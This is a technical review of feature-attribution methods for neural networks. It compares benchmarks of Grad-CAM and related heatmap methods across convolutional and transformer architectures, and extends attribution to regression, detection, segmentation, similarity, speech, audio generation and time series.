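A method that runs on every network can still give good heatmaps on one and poor ones on another. In the large benchmark *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that rankings of methods usually carry over from convolutional networks to transformers. In another large benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that they do not reliably carry over. Both groups found large changes for the CAM family of methods, and they tested different networks with different measures, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

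### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues, some of whom also developed HiLRP, tested 13 methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven transformer variants. Every network classified the same 1,000 photographs, and each method explained the class the network predicted. The researchers scored the heatmaps for faithfulness, localization, robustness to small changes in the image, and concentration on a few pixels. They also recorded computing time.

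The first measure of localization is the pointing game, which uses a box around each object. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a point placed at random scores about 0.6. The second measure is the share of total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline, and a random heatmap scores 0.18.

| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM++, box | SmoothGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
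|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention among all tokens | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within small windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced set of tokens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
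| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over copies of the image with random noise added, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

With boxes, Grad-CAM was the best method or tied for best on five of the eight networks, but on EfficientViT-B2 it came last and scored below a random point. With outlines, its lead mostly disappeared. VarGrad equaled or beat it on five networks and averaged 0.50 over all eight, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM.

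Nishankar and colleagues conclude that scoring with boxes had greatly overstated Grad-CAM's success. But their outline measure does more than replace the box with the object's outline, since it also counts the whole heatmap instead of only the highest point. On Swin-B, a Grad-CAM heatmap has 7×7 cells that each cover 32×32 pixels, so some attribution spills over the edge of the object even when the peak is in the right place. A score of 0.51 means the heatmap outlines the object poorly, which matters more to a user who wants to measure a tumour than to one who only wants to know which object the network used.

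Grad-CAM performs poorly on EfficientViT by both measures. The HiLRP study attributed this to the lack of a suitable feature map. Nishankar and colleagues add that the network does end in a 7×7 feature map, but its activations are spread more evenly than Swin-B's (a relative variation of 0.29 against 0.56). They argue that linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every position, so a cell in the map no longer represents its own part of the image. This explanation rests on 20 images and is incomplete, because ViT-B/16 also mixes all positions and Grad-CAM still scored 0.93 there.

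Grad-CAM++ failed on ViT-B/16 as well, and its formula suggests why. It weights each position in a feature map by

α = g₂ / (2g₂ + S · g₃)

where g₂ and g₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the activation at that position, and S is the sum of the map's activations. If g₂ is 1 and S · g₃ is −1.9, the weight is 10. If S · g₃ is −2.1, the weight is −10. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the denominator often comes close to zero when all tokens affect the score through the same softmax.

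Their robustness results fit this account. They changed each image slightly and recorded the largest resulting change in the heatmap. For Grad-CAM++, the average was 0.19 on ResNet-50, 0.21 on Swin-B and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. A few images accounted for most of the ViT-B/16 average. In a rerun with 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the maximum was 523. VarGrad's average spiked similarly on Swin-B, reaching 73.5.

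Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran on only one of the seven transformer variants, ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a class token that attends to the patches, and AttnLRP lacks rules for the attention in the other six. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable method (0.09), but its box score of 0.64 was hardly better than chance, while AttnLRP's was 0.83. These results don't show whether either method would work as well on a different transformer.

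The evidence on faithfulness is weak. One measure blanks random sets of 224 pixels and correlates the change in output with the attribution of those pixels. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.09, with no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets per image instead of the software's default of 100, so using more sets might separate the methods better. On a second measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S.

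Grad-CAM took about 27 milliseconds per image, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds. The slower methods did not localize better.

### LATEC and its three kinds of visual data

Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, includes 17 methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity (how widely scores are spread across a heatmap), and none concerns localization. The benchmark covers images, volumes (three-dimensional scans) and point clouds (shapes described as sets of points in space).

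| Data | Datasets | Convolutional networks | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs, retina scans, aerial pictures | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 | DeiT |
| Volumes | Medical scans of adrenal glands, other organs and blood vessels | 3D ResNet-18, 3D EfficientNet-b0 | Simple3DFormer |
| Point clouds | Faces and two collections of objects | PointNet, DGCNN | PC Transformer |

LATEC counts PointNet and DGCNN as convolutional networks, although they work on points and not on a pixel grid.

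For each measure, Klein and colleagues ranked the methods, using 50 inputs from every dataset, and then averaged the ranks. They found only small differences between convolutional networks and transformers, except for CAM methods and LRP. The results for images include:

| Method | Faithfulness rank, convolutional | Faithfulness rank, transformer | Robustness rank, convolutional | Robustness rank, transformer |
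|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 11 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Score-CAM | 5 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2 | 11 |
| LIME | 14 | 13.5 | 14 | 12.5 |

Expected gradients, also called GradientSHAP, is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. LATEC's transformer ranking covers 17 methods, including three attention methods. The ranks here exclude those three, so both columns compare the same 14 methods. Half ranks indicate ties.

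Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation between the two architectures is 0.72 for faithfulness and only 0.35 for robustness. Without LRP and the three CAM methods, the correlations rise to 0.84 and 0.90, respectively. Klein and colleagues are therefore right about most methods, but the exceptions include Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used. Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients, changed much less between architectures than the other two CAM methods.

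Two details of the set-up affect these ranks. For LRP, Klein and colleagues used different propagation rules on convolutional networks and on transformers, so its fall in robustness may come from the rules as much as from the architecture. For LIME and the general form of SHAP, they used only ten altered copies of each image to score a grid of 196 patches, whereas Jain and colleagues used 1,000. With so few copies, both methods would probably rank near the bottom on any network, which would make the rankings look more alike across networks.

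The kind of data mattered more than the architecture. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM ranked third of 14 in faithfulness for images and last for volumes, where its heatmaps were much coarser. LIME ranked last for images and tied for second for point clouds, which have far fewer features.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of networks explains a good part of the conflict. LATEC's only image transformer is DeiT, which has nearly the same design as ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues also included hybrid networks and networks with windowed or linear attention. The rank correlation of their box scores averaged 0.35 across all pairs of networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

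However, small differences in score affect these figures. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods had box scores of at least 0.92, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 is ten photographs in 1,000. The outline scores separate the methods better, but they exist for only six gradient and CAM methods. Ranking those six by outline score gives a correlation with ResNet-50 of 0.82 to 0.97 for the five transformers other than EfficientViT, and about −0.1 for both versions of EfficientViT. Ranking them by box score gives 0.50 to 0.69 for the five transformers and roughly zero for EfficientViT. Six methods are too few for precise correlations, but the gap between EfficientViT and the other transformers is wide. It suggests that the ranking fails to carry over mainly when a model uses linear attention, which LATEC didn't test.

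The benchmarks also measure different things. LATEC ranks methods against each other on the same network, so its ranks would stay the same if all the methods got worse together. Box scores can show such a decline. Integrated gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50 but only 0.64, close to chance, on ViT-B/16, and the plain gradient fell from 0.82 to 0.65.

Comparing raw faithfulness scores between networks can be misleading because the usual deletion test depends on how confident a network's outputs are. Two networks can rank the parts of an image identically and still have different deletion curves. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) propose an alternative. They first fine-tune the network on images with a missing patch, so that the test images resemble its training data. They then remove one patch at a time, rank the patches by how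 much each removal lowers the class score, and correlate this ranking with the patches' attributions. In tests of 23 methods, they found that changes in network design consistently affected the quality of the attributions.

Averaging over measures can hide further reversals. Expected gradients had the best average robustness rank in LATEC's main results for images, 4.2 out of 17. It ranked first on three closely related measures but sixth, seventh and ninth on the other three. It ranked seventh on max-sensitivity, the only robustness measure that Nishankar and colleagues used, and in their benchmark it was significantly less robust than the best method, RISE. Grad-CAM ranked first on one of LATEC's robustness measures and twelfth on another, for an average of 6.5. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks beside each average.

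Differences in software matter too. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with their own short program, its average sensitivity was 0.27, compared with 1.94 with the standard library. ResNet-50 scored 0.32 in the same rerun. Grad-CAM looks about seven times less stable on the transformer than on ResNet-50 with the library, but not with their own program. The large rise for Grad-CAM++ appeared with both programs.

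The two groups also treated negative scores differently. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values, while Klein and colleagues kept only positive attribution. Neither choice affects Grad-CAM's standard heatmap, which has no negative values, but both change the output of gradient methods, which does. Hesse and colleagues found that signed scores were often more faithful than absolute ones, so both benchmarks may understate how well gradient methods work.

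Finally, the networks in the 2026 benchmark also differ in size, from 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer families on pictures of pets and chest X-rays. In most comparisons, explanations of larger networks did not localize better, which makes size a less likely cause of the benchmark's results. None of their networks used linear attention, though, so size could still play some part in the EfficientViT results.

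### Do different networks recognize the same regions?

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) were more optimistic in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*. They reasoned that if two networks learn from the same data, the features that one relies on should also be useful to the other. To test this, they computed a heatmap on one network, multiplied the image by it so that low-scored regions went dark, and gave the result to other networks. They computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and soundness saliency, which searches for a mask that keeps the network confident when parts of another image replace everything outside it.

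| Heatmap from | Method | Accuracy of the same network | Accuracy of EfficientNet-B6 | Accuracy of EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap (full image) | – | 78.4% (B7), 89.9% (ViT) | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Soundness saliency | 74.1% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Grad-CAM | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer | Soundness saliency | 88.8% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
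| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 58.6% | 44.2% | 43.5% |

With soundness saliency, the convolutional networks lost only about four percentage points on regions that a transformer had selected. Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features.

The experiment has no comparison with random masks that leave an equal area visible. If the soundness masks kept most of each image, every network would have done well whatever the masks highlighted. The experiment also tested transfer between architectures in only one direction, since no transformer received regions that a convolutional network had selected. And it did not compare rankings of methods, so it can't resolve the disagreement between the benchmarks. Grad-CAM can explain one network well and another badly even when both recognize the same dog. The Grad-CAM results may reflect this problem, since EfficientNet-B6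 had 44% accuracy with heatmaps from the transformer and 56% with those from EfficientNet-B7.

### Choosing a method for an untested network

LATEC's results give a reasonable first guess at how most gradient methods will rank on a convolutional network or plain vision transformer that neither benchmark includes. Expected gradients is a sensible one to try. The ranking is only relative, so even the best method may perform poorly.

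Grad-CAM needs to be tested on each new transformer, even one that ends in a grid of features, as EfficientViT does. If the network uses linear attention, users should expect Grad-CAM to fail until a test shows otherwise. Neither benchmark provides evidence on Mamba or other state space models, and neither includes signals such as sound and time series.

Training can matter even when the architecture stays the same. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares two copies of the same vision transformer, one fine-tuned in full and one with its internal weights frozen, and finds that they focused on different regions of the image. A user who fine-tunes a network from either benchmark should therefore repeat the tests on the fine-tuned version.

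Such a test can use just two or three methods of different kinds and a few hundred images with bounding boxes around the objects. The user fixes the layer and settings in advance. A plain blob in the middle of the image is a useful baseline, because it also scores well when the boxes are large and central. Any method that beats the blob should then go through a deletion test. Checking the scores of individual images also helps, because a few extreme ones can dominate the average.

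## What happens when the task is not classification?

The methods described so far explain a single number, usually a classifier's score for one class. Other tasks may not produce a number that fits the user's question. A predicted price needs a reference value for comparison, an object detector outputs many boxes, a similarity model takes two inputs, and a speech recognizer outputs a sentence. The user then has to define a number before applying an attribution method, and that definition determines what the attribution scores mean.

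### Regression

A classifier's score of zero often marks the boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", so zero is a natural point of comparison, but it rarely is when a model predicts a price. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the user should state a reference value as part of the question, for example "why 300 and not 280?"

Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands of dollars, as 2 × floor area + 20 × rooms + 1 × garden area:

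| Feature | This house | Average house | Score against 0 | Score against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 105 m² | 90 m² | 210 | 30 |
| Rooms | 3 | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| Garden | 30 m² | 40 m² | 30 | −10 |
| Total | 300 | 280 | 300 | 20 |

The garden adds $30,000 compared with a price of zero but takes away $10,000 compared with the average house. Both scores are correct. Letzgus and colleagues consider completeness crucial in regression because it puts the scores in the same unit as the price.

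Different inputs can have the same reference value, though. A house with 95 m² of floor, three rooms and a 30 m² garden also costs 280, and if that house is the reference, floor area gets the full 20. Averaging over several such houses reduces the influence of any one of them but takes more computation.

LRP has a different problem because it uses no reference input. Subtracting 280 from the model's final constant leaves the scores at 210, 60 and 30, and no feature receives the −280. Rescaling the scores to sum to 20 gives 14, 4 and 2, so the garden still appears to raise the price.

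Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains a copy of the network to predict the difference from the reference value. The other, called restructuring, rewrites the last two layers without changing what they compute, so that the reference value absorbs the largest activations.

An auction illustrates the aim. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the higher bid sets the price. Relative to a price of zero, the Shapley values of the bids are 650 and 450. If the seller would keep the item for anything under 1,000, only the first bidder contributes to the gain of 100. A small ReLU network can compute the price as half the sum of the bids (1,000) plus half their difference (100). Restructuring the network for a reference of 1,000 reduces each part to 50, so the difference between the bids accounts for half of the total instead of one eleventh.

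On five small datasets, the scores from restructuring had about 22% less error than those from simple rescaling, measured against Shapley values. Retraining reduced the error by 17%, but the resulting scores explain a new network. In a test on molecules, the original network predicted that stretching one bond would change the energy by 1.45 electronvolts, while the retrained network predicted 2.46, so an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original.

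The reference value also changes what a heatmap shows. For a photograph of a 96-year-old, a restructured age model gave positive scores to the whole face when the reference was 10 years, but concentrated them around the eyes when the reference was 80. The second heatmap is more informative than the first, which only shows that an old face looks older than a child's, although this is only one example.

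### Object detection

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a position, a probability for each class and often an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. Hiding part of the image can move the boxes, so an attribution method can't simply compare the same output for the original and altered images.

D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced, extends the random masks of RISE to this case. For each masked image, it compares every proposed box with the detection the user wants to explain:

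similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. D-RISE multiplies the overlap, class similarity and objectness, so a box in the right place with the wrong class gets a low similarity. A box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 gets 0.36. For each masked image, D-RISE uses the highest similarity in place of RISE's class score.

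On the detector YOLOv3, the highest point of D-RISE's heatmap fell inside the object's outline in 85% of cases, compared with 52% for the plain gradient and 42% for Grad-CAM. D-RISE also did better than the gradient in an insertion test (0.56 against 0.46), but the two were almost equal in a deletion test. The comparison gives D-RISE an advantage, because the other methods explained only the class probability and the insertion and deletion tests used D-RISE's own similarity formula.

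An experiment with planted evidence is more convincing. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on images with a blue dot at the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. Users can also draw a box around an object that the detector missed to get a heatmap for it. For one missed backpack, the heatmap highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had found useful evidence but discarded the object at a later step.

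With 5,000 masks, an explanation took about 70 seconds on YOLOv3 and 170 on Faster R-CNN. One run can explain every detection in an image, because all the detections use the same masked images.

### Segmentation

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own class scores. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM by replacing the single class score with the sum of that class's scores over a chosen set of pixels, which can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. The method, Seg-Grad-CAM, otherwise uses the usual Grad-CAM formula.

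Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, so it can highlight areas that don't affect the chosen pixel. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with an activation of 4, and the pixel depends only on the left cell. If the gradient is 1 for the left cell and 0 for the right, the average is ½, and Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 2. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps can extend beyond the area the network uses for the chosen pixel. When they explained "sky" for a whole street scene, the strongest scores fell on a tree. The network may use trees to recognize sky, but we can't tell from the heatmap alone.

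*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes a version that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the average gradient. This gives the correct scores of 4 and 0 in the example. The older formula is still used. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) applies it to three-dimensional scans of brain tumours, summing the class score over the output.

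For segmentation, methods that don't use gradients need a different score to track. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) suggests that Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM could use the drop in the average class score or in the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines. These can give different results because a region can raise the class score everywhere without moving the outline.

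### Similarity between two inputs

Search engines often turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two items by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose each embedding has one entry for colour and one for animals, and each colour or animal word in a text adds 1 to the matching entry. Then the texts "red cat" and "scarlet kitten" both have the embedding (1, 1), and their similarity is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.

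| | scarlet | kitten |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | 1 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0 | 1 |

A method that scores words separately can give all four words the same score, but it can't show that "red" matched "scarlet" and not "kitten", because the contributions belong to pairs of words.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) extends this idea to deep networks with a method called BiLRP. BiLRP runs LRP separately for each entry of the embedding, once on each input. For each pair of features, one from each input, it then multiplies their scores and adds the products over all entries. In a ReLU network without biases, the pair scores sum exactly to the similarity.

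Two images of 224×224 pixels already have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. An embedding with 512 entries requires 1,024 LRP runs, and Eberle and colleagues reduce this number by adding a layer that shortens the embedding.

Other attribution methods can replace LRP in this procedure. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, which average gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, and combine them in the same way. The final multiplication doesn't require the two encoders to be identical, so in principle it could also score pairs of image patches and words in CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions. With LRP, CLIP's transformers would still need their own rules for attention and normalization.

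### Speech recognition one letter at a time

Older speech recognizers can be explained as a series of classifications. DeepSpeech cuts a recording into short frames and summarizes each frame's sound spectrum in 26 numbers. It then predicts one of 28 characters for each frame, using that frame, the nine before it and the nine after it.

Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, computed 19 × 26 = 494 scores for each prediction. A recording of 100 frames therefore has 49,400 scores, which they summarized in three ways:

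- They showed the scores at one fixed position in the window, such as the influence of each frame on its own letter.
- They followed one frame through all the windows that contained it and added up its influence on the different letters.
- They added up the 19 frames in each window to show which of the 26 numbers mattered for that letter.

The second summary can hide evidence. If a frame contributes 2 to a "t" and −2 to the following "h", its total is zero.

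The attribution methods also gave different results. Across 360 recordings, LRP scores were concentrated in the first ten of the 26 numbers, the absolute gradient was largest for the lowest and some of the highest, and SHAP scores were spread evenly. Markert and colleagues preferred LRP for its speed and detail but didn't run a deletion test, so their results don't show which method was most faithful. The scores also explain only the letter probabilities. DeepSpeech then uses a separate language model to turn these into text, and that model may change a letter for reasons the heatmap doesn't show.

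### SPES: sound and earlier words

Newer speech recognizers are often autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time and predict each from the recording and the tokens before it. If a speaker says "ten years", the model may predict "years" from the sound, from the word "ten", or from both. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) explains each token with two sets of scores, one for the recording and one for the earlier tokens.

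The recording enters the model as a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's strength at each time and frequency. SPES works as follows:

1. It groups neighbouring points of similar strength into patches, using 400, 500 and 600 patches per second for three levels of detail. For speech recognition, the number stops growing after 7.5 seconds.
2. It makes 20,000 altered copies of the spectrogram. In each one, every patch has a 50% chance of being set to zero, the recording's average value after normalization. The earlier tokens stay unchanged.
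3. It compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after each change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ.
4. Each point of the spectrogram gets the average divergence over the copies in which SPES had hidden it.
5. SPES repeats the procedure for the earlier tokens, with 2,000 copies and a 40% chance of replacing each token's embedding with zeros.

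The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If hiding a sound leaves the chosen token, "the", at 50% but shifts most of the remaining probability from "a" to "this", the divergence still rises. The divergence also can't be negative, so SPES doesn't show whether a sound supported the chosen token or counted against it.

Fucci and colleagues ran a deletion test on the spectrogram in steps of 5% and measured output quality. In the table, a higher deletion score is better for recognition, because the score measures errors there, and a lower one is better for translation, because it measures quality. The size score is lower when the explanation highlights less of the spectrogram.

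| Method | English recognition, deletion | English recognition, size | Translation into German, deletion | Translation into German, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding single points at random | 71.4 | 47.9 | 8.8 | 48.5 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.0 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 43.9 |
| SPES | 92.5 | 29.7 | 2.3 | 29.3 |
| SPES with a regular grid of patches | 90.7 | 33.3 | 2.8 | 33.1 |
| SPES with token probability instead of KL | 87.4 | 29.9 | 4.8 | 31.0 |

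Bubble Noise covers the spectrogram with noise except in a few oval areas. It is so slow that the researchers used only 1,000 copies, but SPES still did better when also limited to 1,000. Using KL divergence improved deletion results more than the shape of the patches did. However, the test hides sound by setting it to zero, as SPES does, which may put Bubble Noise at a disadvantage.

The scores for the sound also agree with phonetics. They were higher while a word was spoken than at other times. For "so", they were high above 4,000 Hz, where the "s" has much of its energy. For "no", they peaked near 300 Hz, as expected for "n".

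The evidence for the scores on earlier tokens is weaker, because the deletion test removed only sound. These scores are plausible, though, since they often linked a closing bracket to the opening one, a question mark to "what", and the German "zu" to an earlier "um". For punctuation, the scores on the spectrogram were scattered, which fits with commas making no sound.

It is harder to tell whether a token depended more on sound or on text. Before putting the sound scores and text scores on a common scale, SPES subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread. If hiding sound changes the output 100 times as much as hiding words, this step removes the difference. The combined scores can show which sound or word stands out within its own set, but not how much the model relied on each source.

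### From a prompt to generated sound

AudioGen reverses the task by producing sound from a written prompt, such as "water flows and birds sing". It generates a sequence of audio tokens, which another network turns into sound. These tokens have no labels that a user would recognize, so an attribution score for "audio token 37" would explain little.

*AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks the vector from which AudioGen produces each audio token. For every audio token, it trains a small network to give each prompt token a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the attention that AudioGen pays to that prompt token. Training aims to preserve the vector when the highly weighted prompt tokens are kept, and to change it as much as possible when they are suppressed. Averaging the weights over the audio tokens in the clip, or in any part of it that the user selects, gives one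 score per prompt token.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts with five-second clips. A separate sound classifier labelled the original clip and the altered ones, and the researchers measured how much the probability of its top label changed:

| Method | Change when important words are kept (lower is better) | Change when they are suppressed (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
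|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, generated again | 0.128 | – | – |
| Random weights | 0.196 | 0.195 | – |
| AtMan, which suppresses one word at a time | 0.195 | 0.222 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM on the attention to the prompt | 0.204 | 0.235 | 49 |
| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 | 63 |

When the important words were kept, the sound changed barely more than it does when AudioGen runs again. AudioGenX's large advantage in the other column is less surprising because it trains its weights to cause such a change and the competing methods don't. Contrary to the paper's claim, AudioGenX didn't produce the smallest explanations, since its average weight was 0.455, compared with 0.406 for another version of Grad-CAM.

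The scores can still help a user edit a prompt. For two clips generated from the same prompt, "birds" scored 0.54 in the clip with audible birds and 0.14 in the one without. A prompt for rain "without thunder" produced a clip with thunder, and "thunder" scored higher than "without". But averaging a word's weight over time can hide a brief effect. A word with a weight of 1 for one second and 0 for the other four scores only 0.2.

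### Long generated outputs

Recent models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so explaining every token separately is slow and produces too many heatmaps to read. One solution is to explain each reasoning step as a whole. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. If hiding part of an image halves the probability of each of two tokens, the log-probability falls by 0.69 for each token and by 1.39 for the pair.

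*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the AudioGenX group) uses this sum to explain models that reason about images. Measuring the sum directly requires an extra run for each region of the image, and the paper typically uses 16 to 128 regions. Its method, vStream, learns to predict the sum from attention weights that the model has already computed. vStream has one adjustable weight for each attention head, and training it on 2,000 examples took about four and a half hours. It extends AT2, a 2025 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that uses attention in a similar way to attribute text.

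On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, vStream's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, compared with 0.71 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for average attention. vStream took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, while AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds. Attention weights can therefore help predict an attribution even when they are a poor attribution by themselves.

The correlations should be read with caution, because random scores reached a correlation of 0.31 rather than being close to zero as expected. vStream also depends on suitable training data. Training it on one kind of task and testing it on another lowered the correlation from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65.

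All three methods for generated sequences explain each token while holding the earlier tokens fixed. If a sound made the model write "ten", and "ten" then made it write "years", SPES attributes "years" to the word "ten", not to the sound. Letting the model rewrite the sentence after each change to the input would include the sound's indirect effect, but the new sentence might not contain "years", so there would be nothing to compare.

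### Which limits could better software remove?

Some obstacles come from software written for classifiers. Markert and colleagues had to adapt an existing attribution library before it would run on DeepSpeech, although the formulas still applied. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) similarly adjusts D-RISE to work with the standard version of the YOLOv8 detector, relying on the box's position and objectness.

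The difficulty of explaining a missed object with gradient methods is also largely practical. Petsiuk and colleagues state that these methods can't do it because they have no output to start from. But D-RISE's similarity formula gives a number even for a missed object, and a program with access to the detector's unfiltered boxes could compute that number's gradient wherever a box overlaps the one the user drew. Memory is another practical limit. In the AudioGen tests, one gradient-based method needed about 42 gigabytes, while AtMan needed five.

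Even with better software, someone has to choose the reference price, and compressing a table of matching pairs into one score per word loses information. The choice of a word also has no gradient, because a word either appears in the text or doesn't, so gradient methods have to explain probabilities or internal values instead. When a model picks its tokens partly at random, as AudioGen does, the prompt can explain why a sound was likely, but not why it occurred in one clip and not in the next.

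## In what units should a signal be explained?

Attribution methods score the numbers that enter the network, so for a waveform they score single samples unless the user chooses other units. Each sample is one measurement of air pressure or voltage at one instant, and a recording may contain thousands of them per second. A highlighted sample shows a viewer almost nothing, whereas a highlighted patch of a photograph may show something recognizable, such as a dog's ear. Networks also often respond to a pattern across many samples, such as a pitch, a rhythm or a slow drift.

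### One signal in three representations

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, strength and starting point. Suppose a model takes four samples and outputs the power of the wave that completes one cycle in four samples:

f = (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₄)²

The signal (1, 0, −1, 0) is such a wave, and the output is 2² + 0² = 4. A copy that starts one sample later, (0, 1, 0, −1), also gives 4, because power doesn't depend on where the wave starts.

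Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero highlights entirely different samples in these two signals, even though the model did the same thing both times. For the first signal, the slope with respect to x₁ rises from 0 to 4 along the path and averages 2, so x₁ scores 1 × 2 = 2. The slope with respect to x₃ averages −2, so x₃ scores −1 × −2 = 2. The scores are (2, 0, 2, 0) for the first signal and (0, 2, 0, 2) for the copy.

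In frequency terms, the whole score of 4 sits on the one-cycle wave both times. (The transform stores this wave as two mirrored entries, which get 2 each. Each entry is a complex number, and the shift moves its score from the real part to the imaginary part.)

Haar wavelets offer a third description. They replace the four samples with their average, the difference between the two halves, and the difference within each pair of neighbours. The table includes a copy shifted by half a sample:

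| Signal | Scores of the samples | Score of the one-cycle wave | Haar scores (average, halves, first pair, second pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |

Every explanation sums to 4, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. The Fourier explanation is the most stable because this model responds to a frequency. For a model that outputs only x₁, the time explanation works better. If the input is a single click, (1, 0, 0, 0), the time explanation gives the full score of 1 to the first sample, while the Fourier explanation gives ¼ to each of its four entries because a click contains all frequencies equally.

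All three representations in the table are linear, so a straight path from baseline to input stays straight in each of them. Integrated gradients therefore computes gradients at the same signals in each representation and only divides the total attribution differently. A nonlinear transform can bend the path, which also changes the signals at which the gradients are computed.

### An inverse transform in front of the network

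A user doesn't need to retrain a network to explain it in other units. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, transform the signal and then add a layer that transforms it back before the network receives it:

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

The output stays the same because the added layer undoes T. The attribution method then treats T(x), the input to the added layer, as the input to the model. This works with any attribution method that can handle the extra layer.

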